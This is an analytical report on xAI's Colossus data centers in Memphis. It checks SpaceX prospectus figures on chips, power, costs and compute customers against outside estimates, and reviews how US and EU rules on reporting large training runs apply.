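For Colossus 1, the SpaceX prospectus repeated Musk's figures of 100,000 chips and 122 days. Both are more credible there because SpaceX could be sued over false statements in the document. But "brought online" is as vague in the prospectus as it was in Musk's post, so it's still unclear whether all the chips were working in early September 2024. For Colossus 2, the three batches add up to at least 440,000 chips, a minimum that is a fifth below the 550,000 Musk mentioned in July 2025.

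The prospectus gives no start or end dates for its construction times. The 91 days cannot have begun when xAI started clearing land at Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025, because they would then have ended on 30 May, two months before xAI began installing turbines in Southaven. Epoch AI matches the first cluster with an image from 19 October, 233 days after land clearing began. If the 91 days ended on the date of that image, they began on 20 July. SpaceX was probably counting from a later step, perhaps the start of work inside the building.

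The 64 days for the second cluster are just as hard to date. The cooling equipment that Epoch AI saw in January was probably too small for both clusters, so the second was probably not ready before Christmas, as it would have been if the 64 days had directly followed the first cluster in October. SpaceX's March draft describes the second cluster as already online. It therefore probably came into use between mid-January and 30 March, slightly earlier than the 6 April date in Epoch AI's timeline.

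### Do the two sites add up to a gigawatt?

SpaceX writes that the two sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The three completed clusters in the table add up to only 560 megawatts.

Most of the other chips running in March were at Colossus 1, which xAI had expanded to more than double its original 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 340 megawatts, including about 298 megawatts for the servers. Anthropic's figure of more than 300 megawatts is similar. Counting all of Colossus 1 adds 168 megawatts, for a total of about 728 megawatts.

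The confidential draft lists the same three clusters but gives the total as 0.7 gigawatts. SpaceX had therefore almost certainly counted all of Colossus 1 and two clusters at Colossus 2. The 0.7-gigawatt total also supports Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, for which SpaceX published no separate figure. Musk's January post announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 alone, but ten weeks later his company's figures for that site added up to 430 megawatts.

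| What is counted | Server power |
|---|---|
| The three completed clusters | 560 MW |
| The rest of Colossus 1, from Epoch AI's estimate | 168 MW |
| Total at the end of March 2026 | 728 MW |
| Further power needed for 1.0 gigawatt | 272 MW |
| Total once the next phase is complete | Over 1,128 MW |

To reach 1.0 gigawatt by 20 May, xAI would have had to add about 270 megawatts in the 51 days after the draft. The obvious source is the next phase at Colossus 2. If the added capacity came from there, about two-thirds of that phase would have had to be running. SpaceX describes what the phase will add "once fully operational", so part of it could already have been working.

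Epoch AI's timeline makes this plausible. Its estimate of IT power at Colossus 2 rises from 490 megawatts on 6 April to 946 on 15 June. If the growth was steady, the two sites together had about 980 megawatts of IT power on 20 May. That calculation is partly circular because Epoch AI took the size of the June increase from the prospectus. Replacing the 946 megawatts with the 850 that Epoch AI calculated from the cooling equipment lowers the total to about 930.

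The statement was therefore probably close to the truth when SpaceX published it, but it would have been false on 31 March, the date SpaceX uses for its satellite and subscriber numbers. SpaceX gives no date for the gigawatt figure, so a reader could easily assume it was also for that date.

SpaceX separately claims to be the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The March draft already included this claim alongside the total of 0.7 gigawatts. The glossary in the second amendment defines "gigawatt-scale" as covering facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more. Because a half-finished site or one with a large enough power plant can meet this loose definition, SpaceX could keep Musk's claim and still defend it.

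### Scoring the earlier estimates

The prospectus provides figures for checking estimates that outsiders made without it. Those estimates were not all of the same quantity, so the table uses Epoch AI's factors to convert SpaceX's server figures into IT power or total site power where necessary.

| Estimate | Date | Months before the filing | Estimated value | SpaceX's figure in similar terms | Difference |
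|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: power for 100,000 H100s | July 2024 | 22 | 155 MW | 148 MW of IT power | 5% too high |
| MLGW: largest option discussed for Colossus 2 | May 2025 | 12 | 1,100 MW | About 1,325 MW for the whole site, including the next phase | 17% too low |
| SemiAnalysis: chips in the first Colossus 2 cluster | September 2025 | 8 | 110,000 | 110,000 | None |
| SemiAnalysis: cooling for that cluster | September 2025 | 8 | 200 MW | 210 MW for servers, 239 MW for all IT equipment | 5 to 16% too low |
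| Epoch AI: IT power at Colossus 2, from its cooling | January 2026 | 4 | 250 to 350 MW | 239 MW | 5 to 46% too high |

By counting chillers, SemiAnalysis got the number of chips exactly right eight months early, though with some luck. Its estimate of the cooling was less than all the IT equipment would need, but its estimate of the power per chip was also too low, so the two errors canceled out. Its July 2024 figure is a better test of the method because it depended only on how much electricity an H100 server and its share of the network use.

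The MLGW figure came from talks with xAI, so it was not an independent estimate. The table's January comparison is based on the assumption that only the first cluster was running. If part of the second was also running, Epoch AI's estimate was more accurate than the table shows.

The estimates for Colossus 2 now on Epoch AI's website cannot be scored this way because Epoch AI derived them from SpaceX's figures. Its entries for October, April and June cite page 76 of the prospectus. The estimates therefore cannot serve as independent confirmation of SpaceX's figures.

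The cooling estimate for September 2025 is independent of SpaceX's figure because it came from an image. Epoch AI's June 2026 calculations from cooling and turbines are less independent, because the analysts already knew the number they were checking. Epoch AI seems not to have revised its September 2024 entry for Colossus 1, since it lists 139 megawatts and SpaceX's figure would give 148.

Epoch AI was right to use the better data, and it explains where the numbers came from. But a later researcher who wants to know how accurate satellite estimates are would need an old copy of the page.

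### The cost per megawatt that SpaceX removed

In the March draft, SpaceX wrote that it had built the first two clusters at Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. In the public version, SpaceX removed its per-megawatt cost and wrote only that its construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It also dropped the claim that 91 days was eight times faster than usual.

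At $2.7 million per megawatt, the two clusters' 430 megawatts would cost about $1.16 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2's capital cost at that stage was $18.6 billion, 16 times as much. Both figures can be right if SpaceX counted the building, wiring and cooling but left out the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data center. SpaceX's accounts fit this explanation, since they show capital spending on AI of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far more than construction at the draft's price could explain.

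Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an article based on work by the data firm PitchBook, treated the $2.7 million as the cost of the AI infrastructure and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month from a customer paying $1.25 billion a month. That could be true only of the construction cost. Using Epoch AI's figure of $18.6 billion, it would take about 15 months, not counting the cost of electricity or staff.

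SpaceX gave no reason for the deletion. SEC staff review drafts and can ask a company to support its comparisons, and SpaceX's were open to challenge. The speed benchmark was for a 100-megawatt data center built on undeveloped land, while xAI had started with an existing warehouse. The deleted figure also deserves less trust than the ones that remained, because shareholders can sue over a registration statement that takes effect but not over an abandoned draft.

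The debt tables also suggest that SpaceX was financing new hardware quickly. Between the end of December and the end of March, a category called "Other Financings" rose from $4.6 billion to $9.1 billion. It includes AI equipment that SpaceX had sold and leased back in deals accounted for as loans. The tables don't identify the equipment or its location.

### Turbines, batteries and the risk of losing a permit

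The public first learned from the prospectus how much SpaceX planned to spend on turbines. WIRED reported that in March SpaceX had agreed to buy $805 million worth through 2029 from an unnamed company. In late April it made a $2 billion deal for mobile turbines and related equipment with a vendor it also did not name, and that deal was still pending. The two deals total about $2.8 billion, which Gizmodo rounded up in its headline, *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly $3 billion investment in gas turbines*.

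The April deal came about seven weeks after Mississippi approved the permanent plant in Southaven, and while the NAACP was suing over the temporary one. SpaceX evidently expected to keep using mobile turbines somewhere. It is hard to tell from the dollar amounts how many megawatts it was buying, because the price of a turbine depends on its size, its age and how soon the buyer wants it.

Companies going public must also list the main risks to their business, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* explains. Among these risks, SpaceX disclosed that its data centers rely "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology", as quoted in ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. SpaceX also warned that an injunction or a revoked permit could hurt its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions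 in AI losses*.

Companies list even unlikely risks because a clear warning helps protect them if investors later sue, so this warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expected to lose its permit. The dependence on gas is a more informative disclosure, because SpaceX told investors about it even though it might have put them off. xAI's lawyers described the same dependence to a federal judge later, in June, when doing so helped their case.

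SpaceX dated the battery purchases more precisely than anything it disclosed about the chips. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, so SpaceX had to list its dealings with Tesla separately. Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks* reports purchases of $191 million in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $269 million in April 2026 alone. The April figure became public in early June, little more than a month after the purchases. An outsider could have taken the jump as a sign that xAI was expanding its power supply, even without a new satellite image.

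### A disclosure timed by the share sale

SpaceX published the figures for the first cluster at Colossus 1 more than 20 months after Musk announced that it was online, and 22 months after he said training had begun. At Colossus 2, the delay was about seven months for the first cluster and at least 51 days for the second, which SpaceX had already described as online in the March draft. The next phase became public before it was finished. The delays got shorter only because each cluster was closer to the share sale.

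While xAI was a private company, it had no duty to publish any of this. If SpaceX had not bought xAI and then decided to sell shares, the public would probably still be relying on Musk's posts and outside estimates for the size of these clusters. A government that wants to track a private AI developer cannot count on a prospectus. SpaceX now has to report to its shareholders every quarter, but it has to update the megawatt figures only if they are material to investors.

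Even in the prospectus, SpaceX did not disclose the total number of chips in Colossus 1 or when the clusters started operating. It disclosed that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at Colossus 2, but the passage, quoted in Willison (2026), does not give a start date or chip count for the run.

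## Which training runs took place, and who used the machines

The prospectus's sentence about Grok 5 is unusual because it ties a named model to a named building in a document that investors can sue over. For the earlier Grok models, outsiders have had to rely on Musk's posts, launch events and estimates, which often give the date a stage of training ended but seldom the date it began.

Training covers at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or code. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. A company can truthfully announce that a model has finished training when only pretraining is done and weeks of reinforcement learning remain.

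### From Grok 3 to Grok 5

Musk announced the start of training in Memphis on 22 July 2024. In early January 2025 he wrote on X that Grok 3 had completed pretraining, with ten times the computation of Grok 2. The run lasted about 165 days if it began on the July date, but only about 100 days if it needed all 100,000 chips. Semafor's sources said the full cluster wasn't working together until late September.

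xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. The jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs that it reported that day might look like the Grok 3 run, but pretraining had been over for about six weeks. They were more likely reinforcement learning or work on a later model.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and said it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 trillion trillion operations on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. That would take 72 days at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed and almost nine months at 11 percent. Counted back from the release, those durations would put the start of training between mid-October 2024 and late April 2025.

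Grok 4's training may not have been a single run either. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Grok 5 is planned to have 6 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), twice as many as the base model behind both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Since the two older models had bases of the same size, xAI may have built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretraining. In that case, much of the computation in Epoch AI's estimate took place in 2024.

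The next large base model was V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* reported on 9 June 2026 that xAI had announced the end of the model's training. Later that month, Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* described a model built on V9 that was already in private testing, and Musk said that reinforcement learning was still improving it. The training that had ended by 9 June was therefore probably pretraining. The parameter count alone is not enough to calculate the amount of computation, which also depends on how much data xAI used.

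The start of Grok 5's training is just as hard to date, though Musk has talked about the model for more than a year. At an investor conference on 14 November 2025, he said it had 6 trillion parameters, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. According to 凤凰网, he said on 8 April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. Six weeks later, the prospectus described Grok 5 as in training.

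On 4 August, Musk said on SpaceX's earnings call that the company planned to put all the data from its 25 years of engineering into Grok 5's training. xAI was evidently still deciding what the model would learn from, more than two months after telling investors that training was under way. In December, Musk said that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the training software. The run described in the prospectus may have been an early stage, or xAI may have restarted it since. Grok 5 had still not been released in early December.

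| Model | Start of training | End of training | Chips used | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July to late September 2024 (estimated) | Pretraining by early January 2025 (announced) | Not established | Ten times Grok 2 (announced) |
| Grok 4 | October 2024 to April 2025 (estimated) | By 9 July 2025, when xAI released it | 200,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning (announced) | 500 trillion trillion operations (estimated) |
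| V9-Medium, the base of Grok 4.5 | Not established | Probably pretraining only, by 9 June 2026 (announced) | Not established | Not established |
| Grok 5 | By 20 May 2026 (announced) | Not announced by early December 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The range for Grok 3 runs from Musk's announcement that training had started to Semafor's report that the full cluster was working. The range for Grok 4 is calculated from the model's release date and two assumed speeds, so the true value could fall outside it.

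### Installed chips and working chips

Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 1 gives the same capacity, 278 megawatts of IT power, from 17 February to 22 July 2025. During those five months, xAI launched Grok 3, did at least part of the training for Grok 4, and released Grok 4. None of these events shows up in the physical records. Even perfect daily images of the site would not have shown when one job ended and another began.

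An outsider also could not use the utility's maximums or the turbine permit's 12-month emissions totals to distinguish training from other work or idle time. Even an outsider who knew that every chip was training would not have known how many were training each of the seven models in Musk's statement of 8 April.

In its prospectus, SpaceX measures computing capacity mainly by "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each needs, excluding cooling. The company warns that this measure "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization".

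The definition also largely explains the prospectus's figure of 1.0 gigawatt, which SpaceX dates to 31 March 2026 in the passage on business metrics. At that time, the clusters SpaceX described as online, together with the rest of Colossus 1, came to only about 0.73 gigawatts. The remainder was most likely chips that xAI had installed but not yet put to work. If so, the 1.0 gigawatt figure was correct for that date as a measure of installed equipment.

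### The 11 percent figure

In the spring of 2026, many readers of the technology press came to believe that xAI was using only about a tenth of its chips. The story began with an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, from about 8 April, quotes him as calling the training performance of the company's computing "embarrassingly low". A reposted copy gives no percentage.

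The Information reported the 11% figure, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. The figure was public by 1 May, when ypyl (2026) posted a short summary, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*. The figure covered all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, not Colossus 1 alone.

The memo's measure, model FLOPs utilization, is a ratio:

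utilization = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) ÷ (number of chips × rated operations per second per chip)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses a trillion parameters needs about 6 trillion operations per token. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could process about 33 million tokens a second for such a model. If they process 3.7 million, utilization is 11 percent, even if every chip was assigned to the job the whole time. The chips lose the rest of their speed while they wait for data from memory or from each other, repeat work after a failure, or run calculations the formula does not count.

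The rated speed also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same run can score 11 percent against the 8-bit rating and 22 percent against the 16-bit one. It is fair to compare either score with the 40 percent that rivals find hard to exceed only if everyone uses the same rating.

The press soon began reporting this measure of efficiency as the share of chips in use. Mujtaba's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, did so and also raised the number of chips. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* then applied the company-wide 11 percent to Colossus 1 alone and used it to explain why that building was available to rent.

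A fleet can be both inefficient and partly idle, but the 11 percent figure does not measure how much of xAI's fleet was idle, and it cannot be converted into a number of spare chips. Some of the confusion is understandable, because The Information discussed idle time in the same item, explaining that training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results.

Power readings would not have revealed the problem either. A chip waiting for other chips draws less than its maximum power but far more than one that is switched off. According to ypyl's summary, some teams at xAI reportedly reran completed tests to make their usage figures look better. Those reruns would have used electricity and produced heat without contributing anything to a new model.

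### What hourly load could add

Hourly electricity readings could have shown long periods of high demand. They could also have ruled out some training runs. If a site with 139 megawatts of IT power drew 50 megawatts for a week, it was not using all its chips for a full-speed training run that week.

Telling training from other work is harder. A chatbot's load should fall when its users are asleep, while a single large training run continues through the night. But The Information describes serving finished models as more predictable than training, and an operator can fill the quiet hours with other jobs. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to distinguish, because the model being trained spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving users.

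Power readings taken several times a second would be better evidence of training. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results together. The exchange needs much less power, so the total load rises and falls with every step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes swings large enough to threaten grid equipment. Thousands of unrelated user requests would not normally produce such a regular pattern, and hourly averages would hide it.

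The same paper explains how operators can smooth the swings by running extra computation during the pauses, using controls on the chips or storing energy. Each method also makes training harder to recognize from outside. xAI has hundreds of large batteries in Memphis, and SpaceX says in its prospectus that they help stabilize operations. A meter on the utility's side of the batteries could miss most of the swings.

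Useful monitoring would require fast meters close to the computing halls, and installing them would require the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Even then, an observer could infer from the readings only that a large synchronized job was probably running, not which model it was producing or for whom.

### Anthropic takes over Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but in May 2026 Anthropic became its largest user. An agreement with SpaceX, announced on 6 May, gave Anthropic all of the site's computing capacity, over 220,000 GPUs. Converge Digest reported that Anthropic planned to use this capacity to expand its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscriptions. Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, wrote that the capacity was for inference (running finished models), according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

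Epoch AI has a high-resolution image of Colossus 1 from 15 June, 40 days after the announcement. It shows no major changes since February except some new solar panels beside the building. The last important change before that was the removal of the remaining air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI dates to 11 February. Epoch AI states that its 1 June date for Anthropic's arrival is an assumption, based on the companies' statement that the capacity would be available within May.

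There was no reason for the image to look different, because Anthropic needed the same chips, power and cooling, and its engineers could work from anywhere. A thermal image or hourly load data might have shown a change if the building had gone from mostly idle to busy, but neither would have identified the new user.

The original wording of SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May suggests that some chips were idle or about to become so, though not how many or at which site. SpaceX wrote that such contracts let it "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", as quoted by Business Insider. In the amendment of 3 June, SpaceX changed "unused compute capacity" to "a portion of the compute capacity" and assured investors that it had enough for its own models. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) still described SpaceX as renting out its unused capacity.

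Tom's Hardware's explanation was that the mix of chip types at Colossus 1 made it inefficient for training but suitable for inference. This is plausible, because the fastest chips in a synchronized run have to wait for the slowest, whereas separate user requests can go to whichever chip is free. But most of the mix came from 30,000 newer GPUs that Musk announced in July 2025, and xAI could have left those out of a run. Colossus 2 had a newer and more uniform cluster, which seems a sufficient reason for moving the training there.

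The terms became public in stages. The prospectus disclosed the price two weeks after the announcement, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported it the same day. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026. The passage Willison quotes from the May version extends the agreement to Colossus 2 but doesn't say how many chips it covers. The June amendment gives a total of about 325,000 across both sites, which implies roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2.

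The June version also lets either company end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after the first three months. They could therefore end long before 2029, and SpaceX says it can take the capacity back for its own use. Outsiders might find that change no easier to detect than Anthropic's arrival.

### Cursor, Google and Reflection

The coding company Cursor had reached an agreement with SpaceX in April. SpaceX would provide "certain GPU cluster compute capacity", and the two companies would work together to improve Grok and possibly develop new models. SpaceX also acquired an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it gave up the option, it would owe a termination fee of $1.5 billion and another $8.5 billion for services under the computing agreement. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports. Any chips Cursor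 was using were then being used by SpaceX itself rather than by a customer.

Google's contract with SpaceX became public on the day the companies signed it. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported SpaceX's filing on Friday 5 June. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) dates the filing to 3 June, but that cannot be right because the text it quotes describes an agreement made on 5 June. Under the contract, Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and pays the full fee from October 2026 through June 2029.

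Dallas Express reports that if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, Google could leave the deal after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips for a lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal. Google called the arrangement a short-term bridge.

SpaceX did not disclose which data center Google would use, according to ChatAI's *SpaceX Lands Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Infrastructure Deal With Google* (2026). Saleem places most of Google's capacity at Colossus 2, and the prices support this. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the average of $3,800 that Anthropic pays for a mix that includes many older chips. Anthropic had also already taken all of Colossus 1.

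The fourth customer is Reflection, a startup that develops open-source AI. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029 for GB300 chips in Colossus 2. Saleem reports that the contract ends in June 2029 and is worth $6.3 billion, but that total equals 42 monthly payments, which would run through December 2029. Reflection's monthly fee would pay for about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price per chip, or about 39,000 at Anthropic's average price.

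| Customer | Capacity disclosed | Site | Main payment | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No number | Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI | $8.5 billion services fee if SpaceX did not buy the company | SpaceX's prospectus gives the terms |
| Anthropic | About 325,000 GPUs | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Announcement on 6 May 2026; price on 20 May; number of chips by 3 June |
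| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | Not disclosed, probably Colossus 2 | $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 | SpaceX filing on 5 June 2026 |
| Reflection | GB300s, number inferred as 18,000 to 39,000 | Colossus 2 | $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 | Press report by 22 June 2026 |

Specialists who follow the site have to rely on such announcements to work out who uses it. On 12 August, Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 listed Anthropic, Cursor and xAI as users. It did not list Reflection, which was due to begin full payments six weeks earlier, or Google, whose capacity was due to increase through September.

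These contracts affect any estimate of how large a model xAI could train. Epoch AI's late November figure for Colossus 2 corresponds to about 580,000 GPUs. If Google's chips are there and every customer has received its full share, about 330,000 to 350,000 remain for xAI, including Cursor. Assuming that xAI uses the whole site would then overestimate its share by at least 65 percent. xAI also needs some of the remaining chips to serve Grok's users, including the military ones described in the Southaven lawsuit, which leaves fewer for training Grok 5.

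## What xAI had to report to the federal government

xAI always knew where its chips were and which of them were training a model, and the federal government once set out to collect that kind of information. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. xAI built and doubled much of Colossus 1 between those dates.

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to impose two reporting requirements. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a serious security risk, would report any current or planned training, how they protected the finished model, and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would report its existence, location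 and total computing power.

The order set provisional thresholds until Commerce could write its own. The reporting rules covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. They covered a cluster if it sat in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 11 and a half days.

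### Was Colossus 1 over the limit?

The answer depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Both ratings exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the rated speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

| Number format | One H100, per second | 100,000 H100s, per second | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
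|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 1 quadrillion | 0.99 × 10²⁰ | About 101,100 |
| 8-bit | About 2 quadrillion | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | About 50,600 |

The cluster that Musk said was online in September 2024 was about 1,100 chips short of the limit if its computing power is counted with 16-bit numbers, and at almost double the limit if counted with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit count fits the order's wording better, because the order refers to a theoretical maximum and developers can train models on H100s partly with 8-bit numbers. On that count, Colossus 1 passed the limit between 11 August and 2 September, according to Epoch AI's estimates of its size.

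When xAI doubled the cluster, the first 1 or 2 percent of the added chips would have taken it over the limit even at 16 bits, so the choice of format soon stopped mattering. The word "potential" matters more, because the order covered acquiring and developing potential clusters, and a company could not reasonably wait until the last rack was installed to report one. On that reading, xAI's plan for 100,000 chips was reportable in the spring of 2024, before the public announcement.

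The order probably covered Grok 3's training too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would pass 10²⁶ operations even at 12 percent of its rated 16-bit speed. About two weeks before the order was revoked, Musk announced that Grok 3's pretraining was complete.

### A survey that came before Memphis

The order told Commerce to require the reports, so a company's obligation depended on what Commerce then demanded. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defense relies on. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out the survey on 26 January 2024. The White House said that month that the government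 was also already requiring reports on large clusters, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

xAI approached Memphis 37 days after BIS issued the survey. Even a complete and honest answer to the original questions could hardly have included the Electrolux factory, unless xAI answered late or BIS asked for updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, a week after Musk announced that Colossus was online. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to email BIS every quarter about any qualifying cluster or training run planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

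If that rule had been in force in early 2024, xAI's notice of 15 April would have had to cover its plans up to 15 October. By mid-April, xAI had probably settled on Memphis and wanted the cluster running by June. So 51 days before the chamber's announcement, BIS would have known that a very large cluster was coming. No outsider's record of Colossus 1 gave a usable warning that early.

The draft did not require BIS to ask for a cluster's address or computing power, although the order had called for both. BIS's questions had to cover a list of other subjects, including training activities, the protection of models and the results of safety tests, so BIS would have had to add address and computing power itself. The quarterly notice would have shown that xAI planned a training run within six months, but not the day the run began.

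BIS had improved some definitions. It counted reinforcement learning as training, so a company could not have treated its reporting duty as finished when pretraining ended. It specified that companies should calculate a cluster's speed without sparsity, though it still did not choose a number format. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center, so xAI's two Memphis sites might have counted as one cluster if the company had joined them with fast enough links.

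The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. By then, Colossus 1 had been running with 100,000 chips for 140 days, based on Epoch AI's date.

No public record shows whether xAI received the survey or reported the cluster. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024), another law firm's note, reports that Commerce had collected initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers. The names of those companies are confidential. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense.

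In its draft rule, published nine days after the date of Musk's claim, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds at the time. This is weak evidence that BIS had no report of Colossus 1 on file. If it had one and counted in 8-bit operations, it would have known that the number was at least one. But BIS may have counted differently, or chosen a vague range to avoid revealing what companies had told it.

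### The rules in December 2026

No federal duty to report large clusters or training runs has replaced the order. However, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to let the Commerce Department review their models for national security risks before release, the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported in May, citing Reuters. Officials who receive a model for review learn that a training run has ended, but not where it took place or when it started.

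The federal government is now adding reports on electricity. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, about 1,400 sites. The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for 2026. EIA has not stated in its notice whether answering will be compulsory.

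The survey could fill the largest gap in the Memphis utility's figures. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) wrote that its pilot surveys asked about on-site generation as well as yearly electricity use. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had pressed for a mandatory survey in March, and EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied 15 days later that the agency planned to develop one after testing its questions. The first pilots, which EIA (2026) announced on the day Warren sent her letter, covered Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, so they left out Memphis and Southaven.

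The public would not see xAI's answers, because EIA plans to publish only combined figures under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law also keeps other agencies from using a company's answers for enforcement. Even the statisticians who see the answers could not tell from a yearly total when a training run took place.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, will provide a second source of figures, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The act is mainly about permits and grid costs, but utilities will also have to separately report their electricity sales to data centers, as Edwards (2026) explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* when the Senate passed the bill. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, adds that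 the act requires the EIA to include computing loads in Form 861, its regular survey of utilities.

That could reveal more than the new survey. EIA publishes Form 861 results for each utility, and xAI is probably MLGW's largest data center customer by far. If EIA publishes the new figures the same way, anyone could estimate how much grid electricity Colossus 1 used in a year. The figures would still leave out the turbines' output. Colossus 2's use would be harder to identify because TVA supplies it directly and would report it together with that of any other data centers it serves.

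The state laws on advanced AI cover safety rather than data centers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish their safety procedures and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They do not have to disclose where they trained a model, how many chips they used or when training began. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

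The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to report when a training run starts. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. At 40 percent of their 16-bit rating, 100,000 H100s reach that threshold in about three days, so the notification would be due within about 17 days of the start. It may even be due before the start, because a company that has reserved 100,000 chips knows how large a run it is planning. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the act does not require it to publish the notification dates or the locations of the computers. A company does not have to report a model that it never intends to offer in the EU.

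The Data Center Oversight Act would reveal more about the buildings than any other proposal in Congress. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced it at the end of October. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the bill would require EIA to collect and publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers. Operators would also have to disclose nondisclosure agreements with public officials, such as the ones MLGW staff signed in 2024. Operators could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports.

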